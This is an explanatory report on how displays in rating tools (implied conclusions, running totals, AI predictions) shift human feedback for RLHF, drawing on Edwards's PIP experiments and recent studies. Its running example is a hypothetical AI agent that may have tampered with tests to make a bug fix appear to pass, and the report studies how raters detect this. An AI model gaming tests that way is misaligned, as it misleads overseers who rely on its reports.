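# How showing raters implications, running totals and AI predictions changes human feedback for AI training

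## What raters judge, what they can be shown, and how a shift is measured

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgments about an AI system's behavior, which developers use to train, test or oversee the system. This report calls the people who make these judgments raters; they are also known as annotators or labelers. A rater may see only the item being judged, such as two answers to the same question. The screen can also include a display, meaning computed information shown beside the item, such as what the rater's own estimates imply, a running total of earlier answers, or another AI model's assessment.

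What people are shown can change their answers. Research on this effect goes back to the 1960s, when the psychologist Ward Edwards and coworkers at the University of Michigan ran experiments on computer aids for military warning. Developers of AI systems face a similar design choice when they decide what a rating tool will show. The effect of a display is hard to judge because it may make answers more extreme, more accurate, both or neither, and a change in extremeness is much easier to see than a change in accuracy.

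### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The best-known use of ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the simplest version into four steps. Raters rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters judged the same outputs, the developers combine their judgments, for instance by majority vote. They then fit a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same human comparisons.

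The usual fitting rule for the reward model comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons known as Bradley-Terry. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives it from the assumption that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. For two outputs A and B with reward scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

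If two outputs, A and B, have equal scores, the chance that a rater picks A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Developers fit the model by adjusting it to make raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen output. This penalty is 0.13 if the chosen output leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two. Most of the adjustment therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

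Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a scale of five or eight steps, but Lambert notes that in well-known early work, developers reduced even an eight-step scale to a binary signal before training. After that reduction, a display that moves a rater from "slightly A" to "strongly A" would not change the training data, while one that moves the rater from "slightly B" to "slightly A" would flip the label.

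If 60% of raters choose A over B, the rule fits that share best with a score gap of about 0.4. If a display flips enough choices to raise the share to 90%, the best-fitting gap becomes 2.2, more than five times as large, even though the answers are the same.

AI models now do part of this rating work. According to Lambert, machine-generated data has largely replaced human writing for example answers. The outcome is less clear for preference comparisons. Academic studies find that AI judgments perform comparably to human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

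### Three things a screen can add

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps on its own, to fix a bug in a billing program. The agent reports success and all the tests pass. A rater works through ten entries from the log to decide whether the agent fixed the bug or tampered with the tests.

An implied conclusion is calculated from the rater's own estimates. For example, a rater reads that the agent edited a test file and estimates that such an edit is 1.5 times as probable from an agent that tampers as from one that makes an honest repair. The screen then shows that the chance of tampering is now 60%, if the two explanations were equally likely beforehand. The display spells out a consequence that the rater may not have worked out, but adds no evidence.

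The calculation can also start from a stated reward rule. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared two routes in a simulated delivery task with fixed point values. Some saw each route's partial return, the sum of points it collected, and others saw its regret, the amount it lost compared with the best available decisions.

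A running total combines the rater's current answer with all the earlier ones. After the tenth log entry, the screen might show combined odds of tampering of 58 to 1. This is useful because few people could multiply ten estimates in their heads. But the total stays on the screen while the rater judges the next entry, and it could influence that judgment. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) includes a block diagram of a warning system, with a question mark above the line that carries the combined opinion back to the people making the estimates. Edwards worried that they might pay more attention to the trend of that opinion than to the content of the new information, and that this could make the system unstable. His experiments on this point used diagnosis tasks, which are very different from rating a chatbot's answers, so applying the results to AI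 feedback is an extrapolation.

A model prediction is an AI system's answer to the question the rater faces. For example, a second model might be given the same log, and the rater shown its output, "tampering, 85%". Unlike a calculation from the rater's estimates, the prediction adds an outside judgment, which may be based on something the rater missed or may be wrong. It also creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

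Tools in use do not always fit one type. The rating platform in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) shows raters a search query, the candidate answers, retrieved reference notes and an analysis of what the searcher wanted. The model under training wrote the analysis, whose stated purpose is to ground judgments in accurate information rather than the rater's intuition. The analysis does not name the better answer, so it is not quite a model prediction. But a rater who accepts the model's reading of the query also accepts part of the standard for comparing the answers. If that reading is wrong, the rater will credit the model for answering the wrong question. Such design decisions have had little study, and Lambert calls the rating interface more of an art than a science.

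### How small judgments multiply

The arithmetic behind implied conclusions and running totals is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 60% chance is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5:1, and a 75% chance is 3:1. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If tampering agents edit test files in 30% of cases and honest agents do so in 20%, such an edit has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of tampering.

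Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, joins the two. Write T for tampering, R for an honest repair and D for the new item of evidence. The theorem gives P(T given D) = P(D given T) × P(T) / P(D), and the same expression with R in place of T. Dividing one by the other cancels P(D), the awkward term, and leaves the form that Edwards built his system around:

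odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

The rater only has to judge how strongly each log entry favors one story over the other, and the computer multiplies these ratios. The rater doesn't need to know how common tampering is or remember earlier entries. An irrelevant entry has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the result. If the entries are independent, their order doesn't matter either.

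Small differences between raters' judgments grow large when the judgments are multiplied together. Two raters might start from even odds and go through the same ten log entries, with one judging each entry at 1.5:1 in favor of tampering and the other at 1.2:1. After one entry they are at 60% and 55%, which would pass for ordinary disagreement. After ten, the first is at about 58:1, or 98%, and the second at about 6:1, or 86%. If tampering is rare and they start from odds of 1:20 instead, the first ends at almost 3:1 in favor of tampering and the second at about 3:1 against. A display that shifts each judgment by a few percentage points can therefore change the verdict.

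Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In an example from *odds technical explanation*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, a probability rises from 1/3 to 4/5. The odds go from 1:2 to 4:1, or from −1 to +2 in base-2 logarithms, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 8, or three bits. An entry judged at 1.5:1 adds 0.58 bits, and ten such entries add 5.8. An entry judged at 1.2:1 adds 0.26 bits, and ten add 2.6. In the reward-model rule, the score gap between two outputs is likewise the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other.

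Simple multiplication is right only if the items of evidence are independent once the truth is fixed. In one of Edwards's examples, cancelled army furloughs and recalled diplomats tend to occur together, but if the only reason is that both precede a war, each keeps its full weight. In his other example, a murder inquiry, a left-handed suspect and a blow struck from the left mean far more together than separately. Dependence can also make items count for less together. If the log shows that the agent rewrote a test and that the test then passed, the pass is mostly a consequence of the rewrite, so a running total that counted both at full weight would overstate the case while looking precise.

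### Extremeness and accuracy

The extremeness of a judgment is its distance from indifference, or from the starting odds, whether or not the judgment is right. One can measure this distance in percentage points or log odds for a probability, and in steps from the middle of the scale for a preference. Accuracy is how well the judgment matches a known correct answer. A common measure for probabilities is squared error, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is scored 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if false. A lower squared error means the judgment was more accurate.

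Suppose the rater faces many cases that look alike, and in 70% of them the agent did tamper. For a rater who always answers q, the expected squared error is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

The 0.21 is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfectly informed rater. The other term is the penalty for missing the true rate, and it is the same whether the rater's estimate is too high or too low by a given amount.

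| Answer | Distance from 50% | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 0.25 |
| 60% | 10 points | 0.22 |
| 70% | 20 points | 0.21 |
| 80% | 30 points | 0.22 |
| 90% | 40 points | 0.25 |

Moving an answer from 50% towards 100% reduces the average error until the answer reaches 70%, and increases the error after that. An answer of 90% has the same average error as one of 50%. This is hard to see in single cases. In the seven cases out of ten where the claim is true, an answer of 90% has a squared error of 0.01, against 0.09 for an answer of 70%. In the other three, the errors are 0.81 and 0.49. Anyone who spot-checks a handful of ratings could easily conclude that the display which produced the 90% answers was an improvement.

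If a display makes judgments more extreme, we can't tell whether it improved them without knowing where they stood before. Edwards had reason to want more extreme judgments, because his experiments found that people were conservative, meaning they revised their opinions less than the evidence warranted. In a laboratory task with a calculable right answer, a computer's combination of people's likelihood ratios roughly matched the optimal calculation, sometimes more extreme than it and sometimes less. No objective model of the evidence existed for his largest simulation, so he could rank the competing systems but not show how close any of them came to the best possible answer.

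### Judgments with no correct answer

Much of the feedback that trains language models resembles that simulation. Lambert illustrates the problem with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. Nobody can look up which poem is better. Even on factual questions, the chosen answer is often just the better of two, and both may be wrong. Squared error can only be calculated against a true outcome, so studies of preference ratings need another measure.

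Which test is fair depends on the raters' role, and Coyne separates three. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. The designers' answers to a sample of items are then the natural test, and a display succeeds if it raises agreement with those answers. OpenAI took this approach in its 2022 work on InstructGPT, where applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time faced what Coyne describes as a soft rejection. Raters may instead supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold a kind of authority, as a representative sample of the public.

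Agreement among raters is a reasonable sign of quality when they are judging a fact. Coyne argues that it is the wrong test when raters represent a population's views or exercise authority on its behalf, because genuine disagreement is then part of what the ratings should record. Showing every rater the same number may well bring their answers closer together, and a developer who treats agreement as quality would count that as a success even if it had erased the disagreement the ratings were meant to capture. Even on factual questions, seeing the same display can make raters agree for reasons unrelated to the facts.

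A more neutral method is to randomly assign raters to work with or without the display and compare their judgments. This shows whether the display changed judgments and in which direction, but not whether it improved them, because the unassisted judgments can't be assumed correct. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often raters contradict themselves in two existing datasets with 100-point scales. They took pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (about 20%) were inconsistent in the PRISM dataset and 240 of 673 (about 36%) in PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 under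 one wording and 0 under another.

With this much instability, a before-and-after comparison without a control group proves little. The noise does not simply average out, either. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored harm about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing whether an answer reflects a real preference by checking that it stays consistent over time and across wordings. But a rater who copies the same displayed prediction every time would pass this test, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who steadily misreads the criterion would too.

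The remaining approach is to test the reward model that the ratings produce. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a paper on how AI agents handle private information, tested models on 200 held-out comparisons. Models without reward training picked the response that people preferred 43% to 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Training on human judgments added 29 to 34 percentage points, and the best model reached 83%. In agent training, using a model without reward training as the only source of reward made the agent worse than it had been at the start, but the same model became the strongest source of reward when it was given the human annotations for each prompt.

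If the held-out comparisons come from raters who saw the same display as the raters who produced the training data, a reward model can score well partly by learning the display's influence. The test set therefore has to come from unassisted raters or from experts with more time.

Even a clean test set measures only part of what makes a reward model useful for training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, concludes that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) offers one reason. Ranking accuracy treats every wrongly ordered pair as equally harmful, but some errors don't harm the model being trained, and a few help it. Accuracy measures that weight errors by their harm usually track the final model's performance better, though the correlation can still be weak.

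In a simulated task, experimenters can evaluate the trained system's behavior directly because they can write down the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used two measures. The first was how probable the raters' choices were under the preference rule that the learning algorithm assumed. A better fit shows that people behaved as the algorithm expects, which is useful for learning but is not evidence that they chose well. For the second, the researchers learned a reward function from the choices, computed the best behavior under it, and scored that behavior by the true rewards, on a scale where 0 is random action and 1 is the optimum. They counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal. The method depends on teaching the raters the true point values beforehand, and no one has such values for answers to medical questions or for poems.

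## Running totals and computed conclusions: the experiments on Bayesian displays

The main experiment on running totals comes from research that Edwards directed for the US Air Force between 1963 and 1966. Edwards wanted a better way to combine many weak pieces of evidence, such as radar readings and intelligence reports, into an estimate of whether a war was about to begin. Displays were a side issue, but designing such a system meant deciding what the people judging the evidence should see.

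### Why a computer did the combining

Edwards built the system to counter people's conservatism in revising their opinions. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, studied this tendency with bags of poker chips. In one version, some bags held 60% blue chips and 40% red, and the others held the reverse. The experimenters picked a bag at random, drew chips one at a time, replacing each, and asked how probable it was that the bag was mostly blue. Each blue chip multiplies the odds of a mostly blue bag by 1.5 and each red chip divides them by 1.5, so only the lead of one color over the other matters. A lead of 25 gives odds of about 25,000:1, but people who saw leads that large put the probability at only 80% to 90%.

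Similar results still appear. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people revised their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy as they watched it succeed and fail. Across 3,430 revisions, their beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes's theorem prescribes.

Edwards thought people were better at judging single items of evidence than at combining them. In his Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP) system, people only estimate each item's likelihood ratio, for example for an imminent Russian attack versus continued peace, and the computer multiplies the ratios.

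Edwards first planned to ask for the probability of each item under each hypothesis. Six of the experimenters tried this on all 777 items and found it impossible, because irrelevant detail kept changing the answer. For example, a report of a diplomatic reception with candied flowers on the cake is more probable than a report of the same reception with candied edelweiss, whichever hypothesis is true. Naming the flower lowers the probability by the same factor under both hypotheses, so the factor cancels out of the ratio of the two probabilities.

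### The first experiment

Edwards and coworkers tested PIP in an invented version of 1975, with six major powers and five possible wars. They taught 75 students the history and military technology of this world for about ten hours, gave them a hard exam and kept the 36 best. Two later left, and the remaining 34 worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 items from radar, spies or satellites. After every item, the students compared each of the five wars with continued peace, starting from odds of 5:1 in favor of peace.

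The experimenters divided the students among four systems. The computer combined the evidence only in PIP. The other three groups combined it in their heads and reported the result as odds, as a probability, or as a fair price for insurance against each war. Edwards meant the insurance version to imitate how military staffs worked at the time.

| What people reported after each item | Slope of final log odds against PIP | Final odds of war when PIP reached 99:1 |
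|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratios (PIP) | – | 99:1 |
| Current odds | 0.422 | 4.0:1 |
| Current probability | 0.388 | 4.6:1 |
| Fair price of insurance | 0.273 | 1.9:1 |

The groups agreed closely on which wars the evidence favored, and PIP's final odds correlated above 0.85 with each rival's. But the evidence moved their odds by different amounts. A slope of 0.422 means that when PIP's final odds rose by a factor of 100, those of the people reporting odds rose by a factor of about 7. The journal version, *Probabilistic information processing systems* by Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (1968), reports that evidence that took PIP to 99:1 took the next best system to 4.5:1.

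Edwards described PIP as at least twice as efficient as its nearest rival. Efficiency here means how far the odds move on the same evidence, so a system that gives more extreme odds counts as more efficient. To justify this measure, he imagined a bag with 70% red chips from which, by bad luck, five of the first six chips drawn are blue. One observer puts the probability that the bag is the mostly red one at 45%, and another puts it at 5%. The first is closer to the truth, but Bayes's theorem gives 3%, so the second made better use of the evidence. Edwards concluded that in a realistic task without an agreed model of the evidence, it was safer to ask which system reached a shared conclusion on the least information, provided that it could also reverse its conclusion when the evidence pointed the other way. This is a reasonable way to compare slow systems with fast ones, but it can't detect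 a system that reaches the shared conclusion faster than the evidence justifies.

He also checked whether the current odds influenced the next judgment. For each person, he regressed the log likelihood ratio of an item on the log odds just before it, where a coefficient of zero would mean no relation. The coefficient was between −0.03 and 0.03 for 28 of the 34 people, and coefficients were closest to zero in the PIP group, whose screen did not show the current odds. Edwards found these values reassuring, but a small coefficient can have a large effect over 60 items. If all the items were equally strong and pointed the same way, and a person starting from even odds shifted each log likelihood ratio by −0.03 times the current log odds, their final log odds would be less than half the size of those of someone with a coefficient of zero.

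### The display experiment

The PIP screen in this first experiment already showed what this report calls an implied conclusion. As people moved the five levers that set their likelihood ratios, the screen showed the probabilities that the current item alone would imply if all the hypotheses had started equally likely. Edwards then tested a screen that showed a running total instead.

Eleven of the 34 students came back for the second experiment. All of them now did the PIP task, after retraining on a practice scenario of 43 items. Five saw only the meaning of the current item. For the other six, the screen started at 50% for peace and 10% for each war, then combined each new estimate with all the earlier ones. The screen updated as they moved the levers, so they could see the new total before pressing the button to confirm. Both groups judged the same nine scenarios, the most informative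 of the original 18. The experimenters had altered seven of these so that each favored a different hypothesis.

The two groups' final odds had a correlation of 0.907, so they largely agreed about which wars were likely. But the slope was 0.647, meaning that the running-total group moved less on the same evidence. Edwards's regression line passes through the point where the running-total group is at 1:5 and the other group at 1:4, which gives

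odds with running total ≈ 0.49 × (odds without it)^0.647

When the odds in favor of war are 100:1 without the running total, they are therefore about 10:1 with it, a probability of 91% instead of 99%. Odds of 10:1 become about 2:1. The gap is smaller when the odds favor peace, with 1:100 becoming 1:40, partly because everyone started at 1:5, which is closer to 1:100 than to 100:1.

The slope is below 1 partly because the two groups' final odds were not perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.907, the slope would have been 0.907 even if both groups' odds had been equally spread out. Dividing the actual slope, 0.647, by 0.907 gives the ratio of the two spreads, about 0.71, which is a fairer measure of how much less extreme the running-total group's odds were.

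Each person made 2,700 judgments, five for each of 540 items. The table shows the average number per person in each range of strength, counting ratios for and against war together. The middle column leaves out one person, for reasons given below.

| Strength of the likelihood ratio | Running total, all six | Running total, without the erratic person | Current item only, five people |
|---|---|---|---|
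| Up to 1.1:1 | 2,462 | 2,491 | 2,393 |
| 1.1:1 to 1.4:1 | 150 | 156 | 205 |
| 1.4:1 to 2:1 | 53 | 40 | 74 |
| 2:1 to 2.5:1 | 13 | 9 | 14 |
| Over 2.5:1 | 23 | 5 | 14 |

Both groups gave most items almost no weight. The running-total group gave fewer modest ratios, between 1.1:1 and 2:1, which account for most of the change in the odds when the evidence is weak. Edwards saw the shortage of these ratios as the main reason that group's final odds were less extreme.

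The top range doesn't fit the pattern, because the running-total group gave more very large ratios than the other group. One person accounts for this, having given 113 of the group's 136 ratios over 2.5:1. His judgments on the practice scenario correlated only 0.119 with his judgments on the same scenario in the first experiment, while most other participants' correlations were above 0.8. Edwards noted that leaving him out would have widened the gap between the groups.

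### How far the result can be trusted

The tight scatterplot makes the finding look firmer than it is. Its points are scenario averages, and the high correlation shows that the scenarios pointed clearly one way or the other. The comparison between displays involves only eleven people, six in one group and five in the other. The number of judgments stronger than 1.1:1 ranged from 40 to 462 among those who saw the running total and from 60 to 470 among those who did not. In a ranking of all eleven by this count, random assignment alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in five.

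Participants' earlier training may also explain part of the apparent effect of the display. Three of the six people in the running-total group had spent the first experiment reporting current odds, a task in which people moved much less than in PIP. Only one of the five people in the other group, who saw only the current item, had done the same. Among people with this background, the three who saw the running total gave 2, 22 and 28 ratios above 1.4:1, while the one who did not gave 129. The difference ran the other way among people who had done the PIP task from the start. The two who saw the running total gave 57 and 261 such ratios, and the one who did not gave 18. The person who gave 261 was the erratic one, but the other still gave three times as many as the person without the running total.

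Edwards concluded that the display without the running total was clearly preferable, but the experiment only makes it plausible that a running total makes the display worse, and nobody has tested this properly. The experiment also had no group without a display, so it can't show whether displaying the meaning of the current item is better than displaying nothing.

### Why a running total might hold people back

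Edwards had considered two ways a running total could distort the odds. People might follow the trend, which would make the odds too extreme. Or they might have their own idea of what the total should be and move the levers until the screen showed it. Since people's own totals tend to be too cautious, this would keep the odds from moving far enough. The results fit the second account, and Edwards suggested that people were partly doing this.

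For example, suppose the total stands at 10:1, or 91%, and a new report should be rated 2:1. Setting the lever to 2:1 would raise the displayed total to 20:1, or 95%. A person who feels that 93% is about right will pull the lever back to 1.3:1. The computer then multiplies by 1.3, as if the report had been weaker. If this happens with every item, the computer's total just copies the one in the person's head, and the system loses the benefit of dividing the work between person and computer.

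This account also explains why the modest ratios were missing. Edwards's report includes an experiment by Lawrence Phillips in which six editors of a student newspaper had to keep the running odds themselves. They saw two-letter combinations from their own editorials, ten at a time, and judged whether the computer had drawn them from the beginnings or the endings of words. Most of the combinations barely changed their odds. Three of the six gave most of their weight to "th", which began words about twelve times as often as it ended them, and to "he", which ended words more often than it began them. People who are thinking about a total seem to ignore weak evidence and wait for something stronger.

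The probability scale may add to the problem. *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making* (Fischer, Edwards and Kelly, 1978), a review of the research, describes an experiment by Pitz, Downing and Reinhold in which people raised a probability estimate by a roughly constant amount for each new item. The amount depended more on how many items were still to come than on how informative each one was, apparently because people did not want to reach the top of the scale before the last item. Edwards's screen also showed probabilities, which can't go above 100%. A person who sees the total at 90% with 30 items left may make smaller changes to leave room for the rest. On a log-odds scale, a given ratio moves the total by the same distance wherever the total stands, so such a display might do less harm, but Edwards didn't test one.

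People are also unlikely to notice that their own total is the less reliable one. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), an experiment that paid people for accurate answers to a classic probability puzzle, found that they were surprisingly overconfident in their ability to apply Bayes's theorem.

### Less extreme, but not necessarily less accurate

The display experiment shows that final odds were less extreme with the running total. It can't show that they were worse, because the scenarios had no correct answer. The experimenters wrote each scenario to favor a particular hypothesis, but nobody could calculate what the odds should be.

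Phillips's experiment did have correct answers, because a computer had counted how often each combination occurred in the editors' own writing. After ten draws, the odds that the editors estimated in their heads were about one-twentieth of the correct odds when the combinations came from the beginnings of words, and less than one-thousandth when they came from the endings. If Edwards's students were equally cautious, a display that made them even more cautious would have made them less accurate.

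But the same experiment shows that a computer's total can also be far off. The editors' estimates of single ratios had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6 with the true values, and each of the six editors was either neutral or biased toward the beginnings of words. Multiplying the ratios compounds this bias. One editor overstated the case for beginnings by a factor of 1.32 on the average item, which over ten items inflates the odds by a factor of 16. When Phillips multiplied the editors' ratios as PIP would have done, one set of median odds pointed to the wrong bag and another was more extreme than the correct odds. The computed odds fell between the correct ones and the editors' own only after he removed the bias, a correction that requires already knowing the right answers.

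Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The poker-chip data show the same pattern. When the bags were split 85 to 15, so that each chip was strong evidence, people's log odds moved 0.32 times as far as they should have. The figure was 0.52 for bags split 70 to 30 and 1.42, an overreaction, for bags split 55 to 45.

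Edwards's scenarios consisted almost entirely of weak evidence. In the group without the running total, two-thirds of the judgments stronger than 1.1:1 were below 1.4:1. For comparison, a chip from a 55–45 bag is worth 1.22:1. If the students overreacted to such weak items, multiplying the 60 ratios that each scenario produced for a given war would have pushed the odds too far, and the more cautious judgments made with the running total would have brought the odds closer to the truth. The display experiment cannot show whether this happened.

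Fischer and colleagues found substantial laboratory support for dividing judgments into small parts and combining them with a formal rule. But after several years of field applications, they wrote that no one could say whether aids built this way had improved actual decisions, or by how much. Experiments were impractical in busy organizations, and most important decisions occurred only once.

### Showing people the conclusion of their own beliefs

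A much larger experiment found more support for computed displays. In *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data*, Kim, Kayongo and colleagues (2020) recruited 4,800 people online and asked them to estimate a percentage, such as the share of residents in US assisted-living centers who have dementia. Most participants first gave a best guess and a range showing how sure they were. Then they saw survey data and gave a new guess and range.

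The researchers turned each guess and range into an imaginary sample. Someone who thinks the figure is around 10% but is quite unsure might be treated as having observed ten residents, one of them with dementia. Applying Bayes's theorem then means adding the imaginary sample to the real one. If a survey of 158 people puts the rate at 42%, the combined belief centers on 40%, because the ten imaginary residents lower it slightly. With a survey of 5,208 people they have almost no effect, and the combined belief centers on 41.9%.

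One group of participants saw only the survey figure and the sample size, while a second also saw a shaded band showing the figure's uncertainty. A third group saw the band and a sentence comparing how much information the survey and their own prior belief contained, for example that one held twice as much as the other. A fourth group saw the band and a picture of the implied conclusion, calculated as the belief they should hold given their prior belief and the survey data.

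Kim and colleagues measured success by how close people's final beliefs came to the calculation, using Kullback–Leibler divergence. This compares whole distributions and is zero when they are identical, so it penalizes both a wrong center and a wrong degree of certainty. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen person with the aid came closer to the calculation than a randomly chosen person who saw only the shaded band, so 50% would mean no effect.

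| Survey | Sample size | Calculated conclusion | Comparison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 158 | 59% | 57% |
| Dementia | 5,208 | 56% | no reliable effect |
| Opinion on abortion | 158 | 59% | 59% |
| Opinion on abortion | 5,208 | no reliable effect | no reliable effect |

The effects are modest, and Kim and colleagues caution that the effect for the large dementia survey may be too small to matter in practice. The calculated conclusion helped people center their beliefs correctly, but neither aid clearly brought their certainty closer to the calculated level. Conservatism also persisted, as most people remained less certain than the calculation implied, especially with the large surveys, even when the screen showed them how certain to be.

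Distrust may explain the failure with the large abortion survey. Participants learned that a media outlet had collected the abortion data and a national health agency the dementia data, and they rated the abortion figures as somewhat more likely to have been manipulated. The study measured agreement with a calculation that treated every survey as unbiased. Someone who suspects that a poll is biased is right to discount it, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias, so disagreeing with the calculation isn't always a mistake. A participant who copied the picture without thinking would also have received a perfect score, although the modest effects suggest that few did.

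Just asking people for a starting belief seemed to help. Those who had given one came closer to the Bayesian answer than those who hadn't, when that answer was calculated from a shared starting belief estimated from the whole group. A rating tool could easily ask for an initial judgment.

### Feedback after the judgment

A display can't influence an answer that someone has already given. One could therefore hide all results while people judge and show them between trials, so that people learn from the results but can't adjust the answers that produced them. Whether this works depends on how well people learn.

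Phillips's editors learned a little from feedback. After each of 40 sequences, they were told which bag was correct. When they estimated the single ratios again, the average correlation with the true values had risen from 0.50 to 0.60. Phillips calculated that the data raised the odds in favor of a real improvement from 1.2:1 to 3.3:1, which is only moderate support.

Longer training doesn't guarantee more improvement. Fischer and colleagues describe a 1968 study by Goldberg in which people classified psychiatric patients from personality tests. They worked through thousands of cases over 17 weeks and were told the final diagnosis immediately. Novices improved considerably, but experienced psychologists and graduate students hardly did, and their 65% accuracy remained below the 70% of a simple statistical rule. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020) gave people 200 rounds of feedback on a simple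 updating problem. Most participants started out ignoring the base rate, which is how common each possibility was beforehand. After 200 rounds, their beliefs were still further from the Bayesian answer than those of a control group whose version of the task ruled out that mistake. The researchers linked the slow learning to the fact that people who started with the wrong idea didn't pay full attention to the feedback.

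The editors and the psychologists received outcomes as feedback, which is noisy because an event correctly judged 90% likely still fails to happen one time in ten. A calculated Bayesian answer after each trial would be a clearer signal, but calculating it requires correct likelihood ratios, and if those were available, the rater's estimates would hardly be needed.

### Inputs and final judgments

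The two display experiments seem to conflict, since a computed conclusion brought Kim's participants closer to the Bayesian answer while a running total apparently moved Edwards's students away from the odds their separate judgments would have produced. The results probably differ because of how the answers were used. Kim's participants had the whole problem in front of them and gave a final judgment, which nobody combined with anything else. The screen showed them the solution, and the display was meant to move their answers toward it.

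Edwards's students supplied ratios to a calculation that already contained the earlier evidence, so each ratio was supposed to reflect only how strongly the new item counted. If a student also took the running total into account, the computer could not detect this and multiplied the ratio in as if it described the new item alone.

In the earlier example, a rater judges ten entries in an AI agent's log at 1.5:1 each, and the odds of tampering reach 58:1. If seeing the running total led the rater to weaken each judgment by as much as the slope of 0.647 suggests, each 1.5:1 would become 1.3:1, and the final odds would be about 14:1. The change would be hard to notice in any single rating. This example extrapolates from war reports to AI logs, and from eleven students to raters in general, but small changes in the same direction compound in any system that multiplies its inputs.

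Both roles occur in AI feedback. A rater who decides whether an agent tampered with the tests is giving a final judgment if that decision stands, and may benefit from seeing what the log entries imply together. Someone who chooses the better of two chatbot answers is supplying an input, because the developer will fit a reward model to that choice and thousands of others. If the screen also showed how often earlier raters had chosen each answer, a choice that followed the majority would be recorded as if it were an independent opinion. Even if raters gave the earlier choices only a little weight, the combined ratings would look more certain than the independent evidence behind them.

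Edwards's block diagram already offered a way to separate the two roles. An experienced commander watches the running total and can overrule it if it is absurd. The people who estimate the likelihood ratios need only the new item and the list of hypotheses, so the designer can hide the total from them without affecting anything else. Edwards expected this to be hard to enforce, because operators are curious about what their answers mean and would probably find a way to see the total.

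## Showing scores while people compare two behaviors

Edwards's students were supposed to judge each report on its own, but the running total apparently made that harder. Researchers can also use a display to change people's choices deliberately. An algorithm that learns from a rater's choice between two behaviors has to assume a rule for how people choose, and it will misinterpret the choices of anyone who follows a different rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether showing people scores, training them or rewording the question could bring their choices into line with the assumed rule. They first reported the study in 2025 and extended it in 2026.

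Raters compared short routes in a delivery game where a van moves one square at a time across a grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. An ordinary road square subtracts 1 point, a brick square subtracts 2, a roadblock subtracts 1 more, and a coin adds 1. The researchers designed the game so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to find from most squares.

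### Three rules for comparing routes

For a route of n moves that earn the rewards r₁ to rₙ,

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Most learning algorithms assume that people tend to prefer the route with the higher partial return. The formula is the Bradley-Terry rule with partial returns as the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(partial return of A − partial return of B)

Regret also takes into account where the route leaves the van. Write V*(s) for the total that the van can still expect to earn from square s if it makes the best decisions from then on. In a game without chance events,

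regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

The bracket is the best final score still possible after the route, so regret is the number of points that the route has thrown away. A route made up entirely of best moves has a regret of zero. Under the regret rule, people tend to prefer the route that wastes less:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

For example, suppose each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 point once, and reaching the goal adds 50. The van starts six moves from the goal, and no coin is worth a detour, so the best possible score is 50 − 6 = 44. Path A takes three moves straight toward the goal. Path B also takes three moves, but it collects two coins and ends seven moves from the goal.

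| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 + 2 = −1 |
| Most it can still earn, V*(end) | 50 − 3 = 47 | 50 − 7 = 43 |
| Best possible final score | 44 | 42 |
| Regret | 0 | 2 |

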